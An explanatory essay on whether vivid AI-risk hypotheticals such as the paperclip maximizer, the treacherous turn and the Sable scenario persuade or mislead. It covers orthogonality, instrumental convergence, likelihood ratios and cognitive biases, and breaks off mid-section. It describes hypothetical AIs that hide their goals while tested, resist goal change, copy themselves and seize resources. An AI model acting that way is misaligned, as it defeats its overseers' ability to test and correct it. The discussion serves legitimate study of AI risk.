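# Vivid AI risk hypotheticals: persuasion, evidence and caricature

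## The hypotheticals in dispute and the two complaints against them

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often rely on invented cases, or *hypotheticals*, which range from one-line examples to book-length stories. Most of them concern superintelligence, meaning a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. No such machine exists to study, so writers imagine one and ask what it would do. Some critics think these hypotheticals frighten people into agreement, and others think they make a serious argument look silly.

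The best-known case is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) calls it "perhaps the most compelling example" of the control problem, which is the difficulty of ensuring that a superintelligence does not harm its builders' interests.

### What Bostrom used the paperclips to show

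The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, brought in the paperclips twice, to make two different points.

The paperclips first appear in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. Bostrom claims there that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. In his first example, a machine has serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to revolt. In his second, a machine has a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. Retellings keep only the second example. Bostrom was warning against reading human psychology into machines, whether that leads someone to expect a machine that resents serving people or one that would see that paperclips are pointless.

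An agent with a definite top goal would resist changing it because it judges its options by that goal, including the option of adopting a different one. A paperclip machine that came to care about something else would make fewer paperclips, so the change would be bad by its present standard. Bostrom used the same reasoning to offer reassurance that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would have no reason to make itself unfriendly.

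Bostrom returns to the paperclips when he discusses whether to speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. This time a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He adds a subtler failure, in which the machine builds a world that looks desirable now but has lost something essential to human flourishing. He says that he had space only for a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". Although the paper is the source of the most famous image of AI doom, it ends by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because superintelligence could help against other dangers.

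In the usual form of the story, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that runs a factory has the final goal of maximizing paperclip production, and converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom argues that asking for a fixed number, say one million, would not solve the problem, because a reasonable machine would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed. Suppose its goal is worth 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they do not, and it puts the chance of a shortfall at some tiny ε. Stopping is then worth 1 − ε. If checking the pile and making up any shortfall halves that chance, continuing is worth 1 − ε/2, which is more, however small ε is. The machine therefore keeps counting and acquiring whatever helps it count. Bostrom notes that the result fails if the machine has a special kind of motivation, or if its goal includes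 a penalty for strategies with very wide effects on the world.

That variant depends on a particular kind of agent, which Arbital's online reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* describes. The machine scores each possible future by adding up the seconds that every paperclip in it lasts, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. A note on the entry adds that people who predict a "paperclip maximizer" mean a machine whose goal misses human preferences by enough to leave a world as worthless to people as one full of paperclips, whether or not it makes literal paperclips.

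It is unclear who first thought of the paperclip maximizer. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list. The earliest known message dates from March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. People write conference papers well in advance, so the dates are weak evidence of who had the idea first.

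The disagreement about the lesson matters more. According to the same entry, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine that was never told to make paperclips. Its makers gave it some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks random to a human. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure. In an outer alignment failure, people specify the wrong goal to begin with. Bostrom's version, in which programmers botch the design of the goal system, fits the outer kind much better. The remedies also differ, so anyone who cites the paperclips as proof of danger ought to specify which kind of failure they mean. Better instructions would help Bostrom's programmers, but not makers whose machine never took up the goal they gave it.

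The entry also explains the choice of paperclips, which carry "little apparent danger or emotional load", unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Although the example was meant to be dull, it came to represent the whole subject.

### Two theses that most of the cases carry

A structural point is a general claim that a hypothetical illustrates but that does not depend on its details. Two such points still hold if the AI's goal involves grains of sand on a beach or digits of pi instead of paperclips, as in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

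The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where a position on one axis doesn't determine the position on a perpendicular axis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This lets him avoid an old philosophical objection, that a truly rational being would grasp moral truths and feel moved by them. He replies that perhaps it would, but a machine could plan superbly without whatever faculty that takes. He admits some minor exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

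In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to the claim that nearly every combination is logically possible, which leaves open how easy any of them would be to build. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) contrasts this modest reading with a stronger one that it finds in the classic arguments for AI risk. On the strong reading, a powerful machine's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for human survival. The paperclip story supports the modest reading quite well but not the strong one, because imagining a machine with a strange goal doesn't show how often engineers would produce one. The essay argues that language models, which learn by imitating human text, show vaguely human goals in conversation and do not look like maximizers of anything. It also warns that newer models learn by optimizing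 for correct answers to hard problems as well, and that this training could push them back towards alien behaviour.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. Whatever a machine is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, and controls more resources. In Yudkowsky's short version, a paperclip maximizer does not hate you, but you are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips. Bostrom states the thesis as a tendency and lists exceptions to the claim that agents will try to keep their goals. For instance, an agent might visibly change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. AI Frontiers also reports a 2024 analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in the thesis but thought it falls well short of making catastrophe the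 default outcome.

The argument needs both orthogonality and instrumental convergence, because orthogonality alone can be reassuring. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to orthogonality when he writes, in a passage that the online reading group *Superintelligence 12* quotes, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He concludes that robots without the drives of an ambitious male primate would have no reason to depose their masters. Instrumental convergence is an attempt to supply that reason. A machine that doesn't value power for its own sake might still take it, because power is useful for nearly any other goal.

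All of this can be stated as plain premises, without the paperclip story. One of the ten arguments for existential risk from AI listed by the research group AI Impacts runs roughly as follows. People will build systems that pursue goals on their own, but will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be competent enough to gain power, and so they will steer the future against human interests. Another reconstruction, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, lists the two theses beside a further premise, that a superintelligence could bring any resource on earth under its control. The paperclip story takes that premise for granted, and a listener absorbed in the fate of the earth may accept it without noticing.

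Abstract wording can also be hard to understand. Yudkowsky put a compressed version of the theses to the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) and asked which parts he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the orthogonality statement too "jargony" to know whether he agreed. The problem may have been the jargon rather than the abstraction, since the AI Impacts premises are abstract but readable.

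### Four kinds of hypothetical

The paperclip maximizer is a *thought experiment*, a short hypothetical meant to support or refute a general claim by considering what would follow in an imagined case. It needs no plot or date, and its details can be changed. *Superintelligence* contains others, such as a machine with the goal "Make us smile" that paralyses human faces into permanent grins.

A *fable* or analogy borrows a story whose moral the audience already knows. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) uses King Midas, the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice this way, after stating his point mathematically. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a factory's objective covers output and cost but not the state of the river. If dumping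 more waste saves a penny, the best plan by that objective is to dump as much as possible. Midas's wish was incomplete in the same way. He asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and in AI and Faith's retelling of Russell's version, "everything" included his food, drink and family. The fable conveys the danger of an incomplete wish in seconds, but it doesn't help readers judge how often real objectives leave out something that matters, or how far a real optimizer would go.

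Longer hypotheticals that narrate a sequence of events are *scenarios*. The prominent recent ones are *AI 2027* and the story of an AI called Sable in a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Bostrom wrote an earlier, much shorter one, which appears in the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In it, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but accidents fall as the systems improve, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A research team then tests a far more capable system in a closed environment, sees only good behaviour, and releases it, with fatal results. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. A weak system may have reasons to behave well that vanish once it is strong, so its good record while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave later. Bostrom then warns against reading the story too narrowly and sketches other routes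 to the same end.

The *film comparison* usually means *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network named Skynet makes war on humanity. Writers on AI risk rarely choose it as their own illustration, but journalists and sceptics use it, and it affects how audiences hear everything else. Chen (2014) reports in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom devised the paperclip example partly to correct such pictures. Films had taught people to expect hostile humans programming software to conquer the world, whereas he feared a powerful and wholly nonhuman agent without common sense. Pinker's remarks about robots massacring bystanders are therefore a fair answer to Skynet but hardly apply to the paperclip example.

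### Two complaints and a reply

Both complaints concern a gap between a hypothetical's persuasive force and its evidential force. Persuasive force is how much the hypothetical changes what people believe or feel. Evidential force is how much reason it gives them to change the probability they assign to a claim.

The first complaint is that vivid cases raise belief in AI catastrophe without giving reasons for it. An audience pictures the earth disappearing under paperclips, feels alarm, and comes away more convinced, though it has learned nothing about how likely the event is. A critic in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* made a similar complaint, comparing the worry to religion and saying that believers "have a way of dramatizing their beliefs with an end-of-days scenario". People may also be drawn to these cases because they enjoy them, and enjoyment is no better a guide to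 probability than fear. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* suggests that a hypothetical future AI is "a lot more fun" to think about than present economic and political problems.

The second complaint is that vivid cases make people less likely to believe the argument. Listeners decide that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer, or that the scenario is just *The Terminator* again, and they reject the argument along with the example without considering the premises. Someone who thinks the underlying argument is strong can consistently make this complaint, and will probably feel more strongly about it than a sceptic would.

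The first complaint implies that people who hear the story will end up more worried than people who do not, and the second implies the reverse. The same story cannot make one person both more and less worried about the same question. It could alarm people already inclined to worry and put off those inclined to scoff, so an average over the whole audience might show no effect. It could also leave one listener more uneasy about AI but less trusting of the people who warn about it.

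The main defense of the hypotheticals is that people grasp some points about the structure of a risk only through an example. If so, someone who reads only the premises may agree with each one and still not see how a harmless goal could end in disaster.

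## When an invented story can count as evidence

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The evidence supports the hypothesis only if this ratio is greater than 1. In *Likelihood ratio*, Nate Soares (username So8res) gives the example of a murder by knife. There is a 25% chance that Professor Plum would have used a knife if he were the killer, and a 5% chance that Mrs. White would have if she were. The ratio is 25/5 = 5, so a detective who thought the two equally likely to be guilty should now favour Plum by five to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* points out that the evidence would be just as strong if both probabilities were a thousand times smaller, because only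 their ratio matters.

Now let H be the claim that AI will destroy humanity, and let E be the fact that someone has written a frightening story in which it does. People write frightening stories whether or not the danger is real. If E has a 99% chance either way, the ratio is 1, and a reader who gave H a 10% chance should still give it 10%. Perhaps a dangerous technology inspires a few more such stories. If E has a 99% chance when the danger is real and a 90% chance when it isn't, the ratio is 1.1, and the reader should go from 10% to about 11%.

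If a well-informed person has studied AI for years and come to believe that it will end badly, that belief is some evidence that it will, provided that people who study the subject tend to get it right. But the evidence is the expert's opinion, which a dry memo would convey as well as a story.

Some statisticians would object to any ratio here. The likelihoodists, a school described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, accept only ratios built from objective probabilities. Nobody has an objective figure for how probable a frightening story is if AI will not destroy humanity, because that hypothesis covers countless different futures. The classical school of statistics rejects this account of evidence altogether. Neither objection makes the story better evidence, though, because a likelihoodist would not count its existence as evidence at all.

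### Generalizing from films and novels

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a mistake he called generalizing from fictional evidence. He said that more than half the time, when the subject was advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They knew that these were fiction, and few people would claim that a film is evidence about the future, so it isn't obvious what they were doing wrong.

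Yudkowsky begins by noting that storytellers, unlike forecasters, have to entertain. Correcting for that would not be enough, because a story also has to follow one line of events. A forecaster can give one outcome 60% and another 40%, but a novelist has to settle details such as what the hero is carrying, even where nobody knows the answer. A short label such as "the *Matrix* scenario" then makes these many guesses sound like one claim.

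He then turns to how people come to consider a possibility in the first place. He measures the evidence this takes in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. A claim that takes 100 bits to single out is one among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. Someone with 98 bits has narrowed these down to four and can then reasonably ask about one of them by name. A person who begins by asking whether AIs will keep humans in capsules has picked out one candidate without any of those 98 bits. The numbers are only illustrative, but he seems right that most of the evidence is needed just to get a possibility onto the shortlist, and that a film puts it there without supplying that evidence.

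A film also influences which questions people ask. Someone who starts from a robot war will ask who would win it, and may never ask what range of minds engineers could build or how much depends on the way they build the first one. Finally, Yudkowsky argues that people treat films as historical precedents. They ask "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they would use for a war in medieval Italy. He did something similar in his first draft when he called *The Matrix* an "example", and he left the word in to point out that the film isn't an example of anything.

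Bostrom had made a related argument about what he calls *good-story bias* in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overrate futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar, and overlook dull ones. Hardly any film shows humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and with nobody to take its place, because this would not be much fun to watch. Bostrom thinks such an extinction may still be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat an army of robots.

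Bostrom's remedy for good-story bias is to raise the probability of boring hypotheses and lower that of dramatic ones. This moves probability towards disasters that are hard to turn into a plot, and he thinks it might raise the total probability of disaster. A sceptic who uses the bias to dismiss a thrilling tale of AI takeover therefore has to consider duller routes to the same result. However, Bostrom presents the bias as a supposition, and he calls the data on how people misjudge risk "ambiguous". Some studies find that people overestimate well-publicized dangers, while another suggests that the public judges risk fairly rationally. He adds that even firm evidence about how people judge personal risks, such as car crashes, would not automatically apply to how they judge the risk of humanity ending.

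Yudkowsky later used a lot of fiction himself. *The end is nigh*, the Spectator's review of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that every chapter opens with a parable and that the middle section is a science-fiction scenario. The reviewer found the argument urgent but "not well developed". Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is harsher, though the company has an interest in the matter because it is replying to critics who say that its work will destroy the world. Mechanize complains that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but that this one offers vague theory illustrated by parables and analogies.

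Whether this makes Yudkowsky guilty of the fallacy he described depends on how he uses the parables. A parable that illustrates an argument made elsewhere isn't being offered as a precedent. If the argument still stands without the parable, the charge of fictional evidence fails, but if little is left, the argument improperly relied on the parable. Mechanize's complaint about vague theory is therefore more damaging than its complaint about parables.

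Yudkowsky's other criticisms apply to the book more directly. Like a film, the Sable story has to follow a single, named line of events. The parables also determine what the reader thinks about first, and they may be worse than *The Terminator* in this respect because their authors chose them to suit a conclusion.

### What a reader can learn from an invented case

An invented case can give readers a good reason to change their minds by showing them a possibility, or a consequence of one, that they hadn't considered. A perfect reasoner who had already considered them all would learn nothing about the future from a story.

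An invented story can show that two properties can go together. Suppose someone is certain that any very intelligent machine would also be wise, and so assigns zero probability to a brilliant machine with a worthless goal. The paperclip maximizer describes such a machine, and if the description contains no contradiction, the probability should not have been zero. This matters because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives later. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, mention Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. A reader who moves from zero to some small number can begin to learn from experiments, though the story doesn't help the reader choose that number. The story may also hide a contradiction that nobody has noticed, which is one reason philosophers disagree about how far to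 trust thought experiments as arguments.

An invented case can also supply a possibility that the reader had left out. Wenmackers and Romeijn show how much difference this can make with the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has a chance of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, for a careless one. If she initially thought the two were equally likely, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

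Yet five positives would be very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she considers that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would come back positive. If she gives this explanation the same starting probability as the others, it ends up more than three thousand times as probable as a careless kitchen. Without testing any more dishes, she has strong evidence for an explanation she had not thought of when she collected the results.

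Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a weak AI behaves well until it is strong, can work in the same way. A tester might consider only two possibilities, that a system is safe or that it is openly dangerous. A safe system would certainly pass her tests, and an openly dangerous one would pass 1% of the time. If she started with the two equally likely and the system passes, she should be about 99% sure that it is safe. Then she reads Bostrom's story and adds a third possibility, a dangerous system that behaves well while people are watching, which would also certainly pass. Her confidence in safety falls to about 90% if she thinks such a system was a tenth as likely as a safe one before the tests, and to about 50% if she thinks it was equally likely.

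The story gave her a good reason to revise her estimate, but her new estimate depends almost entirely on a starting probability that the story didn't provide. Reading a second, more gripping version of the treacherous turn wouldn't give her reason to revise it again, since she has already included the possibility.

Philosophers disagree about how such a revision should go. Wenmackers and Romeijn reserve a "catch-all" hypothesis for everything that nobody has yet put forward, and take the new hypothesis out of it, so the old hypotheses keep their relative probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that this is always rational, because a new possibility can change how the old ones compare. In their example, someone wondering what a cinema is showing has considered only thrillers and comedies, and thinks a German film twice as likely as a French one.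 Under the rule they criticize, remembering that the film could be a drama should leave German twice as likely as French. But if nearly all the dramas at this cinema are French, the ratio should shift toward French.

The catch-all also limits how much a new story should alarm a careful reader. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) write in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people apparently learn to recognize when they are likely to be missing something. Someone who knows she is bad at foreseeing technological disasters may already have set aside a 5% probability for AI catastrophes she can't describe. When she reads about a new one, she can move one percentage point from the catch-all to that scenario, leaving her total unchanged. A reader who had set nothing aside has more reason to raise her total.

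The last legitimate use of an invented case is to expose a false assumption. Someone who believes that a machine with a modest target will stop once it reaches that target may change their mind after reading about Bostrom's machine, which keeps recounting its million paperclips. The example leads them through a step of reasoning they could have taken without it.

### Possible, plausible and probable

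Each of these uses has a limit, and arguments about AI often exceed it by shifting between *possible*, *plausible* and *probable*. An event is possible if nothing rules it out. It is plausible if existing knowledge gives it some positive support, such as a working mechanism or an experiment that points that way. It is probable if it is more likely than not. An invented case can establish on its own that an event is possible. It can help establish that the event is plausible by laying out a mechanism for others to check. It can't establish that the event is probable without probabilities from another source.

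A common mistake is to infer that an AI would do something from the fact that it could. LessWrong's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* describes someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument gives no reason why the machine would want to bake them. Someone who argues that a powerful AI will wipe out humanity because it could makes the same mistake. A story in which the machine just kills everyone makes it easy to forget that the argument needs a reason why it would, such as instrumental convergence.

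"Plausible" can mislead, because some readers take it to mean "fairly likely". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use it to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and state that it is not a probability. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

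The team rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They gave strategic deception the same rating, found the evidence on self-copying mixed, and found that the evidence on situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) leaned slightly against. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to the real world. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the team admits that it probably picked too many studies with striking positive results. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

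Uuk and colleagues reject both the alarmed reading of this verdict, that "plausible" means loss of control will probably happen, and the sceptical one, that "weakly" means it probably won't. They add that good evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get, because no responsible researcher would run a realistic test. That is a fair explanation of why so much of the debate relies on stories, but a lack of experiments doesn't make any particular story more likely.

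### Five steps and twenty routes

Two calculations help show what someone gains by attacking or defending a single story. In the first, the story has five steps: a company trains a system with an unintended goal, the system hides the goal, the company gives the system wide access, the system copies itself elsewhere, and nobody stops it. Suppose each step is 80% likely given the ones before it. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

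The whole story is twice as likely to be false as true. A reader who agreed with every step could easily conclude that it is likely, especially since people tend to judge a detailed story more probable than one part of it alone (the *conjunction fallacy*). A critic can point out that the story is probably false without disputing any of its steps.

But the critic has shown only that events will probably depart from the story somewhere. The remaining 67% includes futures that go wrong in other ways. If half of the departures ended just as badly, the total chance of disaster would be about 66%. Anyone arguing that things will turn out well needs to address where the departures lead.

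This calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. It goes wrong if someone estimates each step in isolation and then multiplies. Five steps that are each 80% likely on their own could have a joint probability as high as 80%, if they always occur together, or as low as zero, if exactly one of them always fails. Critics can also abuse the method by cutting the same story into ten steps and giving each 80%, which lowers the answer to 11% even if some of the new steps are nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened.

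The second calculation concerns many stories with the same ending. If there are twenty independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance that none occurs is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 81.8%. That leaves about an 18.2% chance that at least one does. If a critic completely refuted one route, such as the Sable story, the chance would fall to about 17.4%, a drop of less than one percentage point.

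This defense is reasonable for a writer who offers a story as one example among many, as Bostrom did when he followed the treacherous turn with other routes. But a writer can't justify the 18% by telling one story and alluding to nineteen more, because each route needs its own reason for its 1%. In this example, the 1% is made up.

The total depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. It is only 1% if the twenty routes always occur together or not at all, and 20% if no two of them can occur in the same future. Stories about AI usually share premises, such as that people will build powerful systems with goals of their own, so the total is somewhere in between. Suppose every route needs one shared premise, which has a 10% chance of being true, and each route has an independent 10% chance if it is. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the total is about 9%.

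Refuting one of these routes still makes almost no difference. Refuting the shared premise brings the total probability to zero, and halving the premise's probability halves the total. A critic of AI risk will therefore achieve more by attacking what the stories have in common than by finding the silliest one. The reason a single story fails also matters. If Sable's plan fails because no machine could hide its goals from its makers, many of the other routes may fail too, whereas a failure caused by some quirk of Sable's would leave them untouched.

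### The opposite-story test

Readers can use the *opposite-story test* to check whether a story moved them by giving them a reason. They imagine an equally vivid story with the opposite ending. If the second story would have moved them just as far the other way, the first did not move them by giving them evidence. A skilled writer could have produced either story whether or not AI is dangerous, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and which one a reader meets first depends on publishing rather than on AI.

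LessWrong's entry on the cheesecake fallacy gives two opposing arguments about powerful AI. One is that it could overwhelm all human resistance, so people should not build it. The other is that it could develop medicines that save millions of lives, so people should build it. Both assume that the AI would choose to do what it could do. A reader who finds each argument convincing while reading it has learned very little from either.

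Sometimes the two stories are not equally convincing. The paperclip story could be changed so that the machine grows so intelligent that it sees paperclips are pointless and stops making them. A reader who has followed Bostrom's reasoning will notice that this version also has to assume that intelligence brings good values with it. The reader then has a reason to find the original more convincing, and can state that reason without mentioning paperclips.

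The test doesn't apply to a case meant only to show that something is possible. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, and finding another white swan doesn't restore it. Similarly, a story about a brilliant and kindly machine doesn't refute the demonstration that a brilliant machine could have a worthless goal. But the story does count against treating that demonstration as a sign of what most machines would be like.

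The test is also hard to run fairly, because the two stories have to be equally vivid, and they probably won't be if Bostrom is right about good-story bias. A story in which engineers notice a fault, delay the product for six months and fix it has very little plot. A reader who is less moved by it than by a story about the end of the world may only be responding to the better story.

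## How availability, affect and added detail raise judged risk

A story can make an event seem more likely without giving any evidence about it, and psychologists have found several ways this happens. Their classic experiments were about elections, diseases and nuclear power, so applying the results to AI takes some extrapolation.

### What comes easily to mind

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 of them chose first place for most of the letters.

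In another experiment, they played people a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and twenty to less famous people of the other sex. Ninety-nine listeners judged which sex had more names on the list, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another group wrote down as many names as they could remember, averaging about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others.

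Publicity can have a similar effect outside the laboratory. An essay also called *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. An obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders.

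Researchers can check answers to these questions by counting words or deaths, but a unique event such as a nuclear war has no past cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such an event by making up a story that leads to it, and think it likely if the story comes easily or seems compelling. They thought many readers must have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film about one, though they were appealing to readers' experience rather than reporting an experiment.

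In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) came closer to testing the idea by running what was in effect the opposite-story test on a group of people. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although imagining it had taught them nothing about either candidate. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

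The effect was less consistent in Carroll's second experiment. Students who imagined a good season for a college football team became more likely to predict that it would play in a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. The effect might be larger for someone who reads a long scenario about an AI takeover, because they spend much more time imagining the outcome than Carroll's students did. It might also be smaller, because students with no strong view about a close election are probably easier to sway than people who already have an opinion about the end of the world.

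### Judging by feeling

The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging how risky or beneficial something is by how one feels about it. The evidence for it starts from the finding that people who rate a technology as risky usually rate it as less beneficial too. This is odd because high risk and high benefit should go together to some extent, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

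In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) gave just over 200 American students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text discussed only risks or only benefits. One described the good safety record of nuclear plants and the federal regulators who work on site. On a ten-point scale, students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't discuss benefits.

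Finucane and colleagues think the text made the students like nuclear power more, and that the students then based both ratings on how much they liked it. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave some students only about five seconds for each rating, which left them less time to reason. These students had a somewhat stronger tendency to rate risky things as less beneficial, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

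Only half of the texts shifted their target rating in the intended direction. When one did, the other rating shifted as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and got broadly the same result. Texts about high risk lowered the benefit ratings by about 1.0 point, and texts about low risk raised them by about 0.7. Texts about high benefits lowered the risk ratings by about 0.6, but texts that played down the benefits did not raise them.

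They also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings are responsible. A reader might instead reason that governments would not take so much trouble to regulate a technology unless it was useful. The experiments do establish that information about one quality of a technology changes people's opinion of another.

If the same thing happens with AI, a frightening story about a takeover will lower readers' opinion of what AI could do for medicine, even if medicine isn't mentioned. The effect could also make people too relaxed, since someone who enjoys using a chatbot may think AI is safer just because they enjoy it. The affect heuristic better explains how people respond to *The Terminator* than how they respond to paperclips, which evoke little emotion on their own.

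### How an added cause makes an event seem likelier

Every future in which the Soviet Union invades Poland and the United States breaks off relations is also a future in which the United States breaks off relations, so the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any events A and B. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

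Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters for this mistake in July 1982, at a congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many of them used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high guesses from dominating the average.)

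The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the collapse in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Relations would quite probably collapse after an invasion, and that high probability raises the estimate for both events together. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among students, who gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

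Some details have more influence than others. In another experiment, students ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a mild-mannered smuggler. They rated it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee, even though the second conclusion includes the first. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not otherwise have occurred to people.

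The paperclip story supplies a motive that meets at least two of these conditions. "An AI kills everyone" sounds arbitrary, but adding "because it needs their atoms for paperclips" explains the killing with a motive few people would have thought of. The longer claim must still be less likely, because an AI could kill everyone for many other reasons. The essay *Burdensome Details* applies the Istanbul result to futurists in general, who can make a history of the future more convincing by adding details that make it less probable. It also warns that people who avoid the mistake when they see the two claims side by side may still make it when they see only the detailed one.

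Some psychologists think the conjunction fallacy comes partly from people misreading the wording. A person who sees both options may take "a suspension of relations" to mean a suspension without an invasion. This can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version.

A better defense of the forecasters is that none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland had learned of a way the suspension could happen that the other group may have overlooked. If so, the story served a legitimate purpose of an invented case, and the 0.14% may have been the worse estimate. The results show that the two averages can't both be right, but not whether the forecasters who read about Poland overestimated the risk or the others underestimated it.

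Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Using scenarios to estimate probability, however, favors outcomes that follow from a chain of likely-looking steps over outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. A reader may therefore overrate the probability of the Sable story while underrating the total chance of disaster by twenty different routes.

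### Absorption in a story

A longer story with a plot can absorb readers in a way that a single cause does not. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied this absorption, which they call *transportation* and define as the focusing of a reader's attention, imagination and emotions on the events of a story. They measured it by asking readers, for example, whether they could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. In three of their four experiments, participants read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall.

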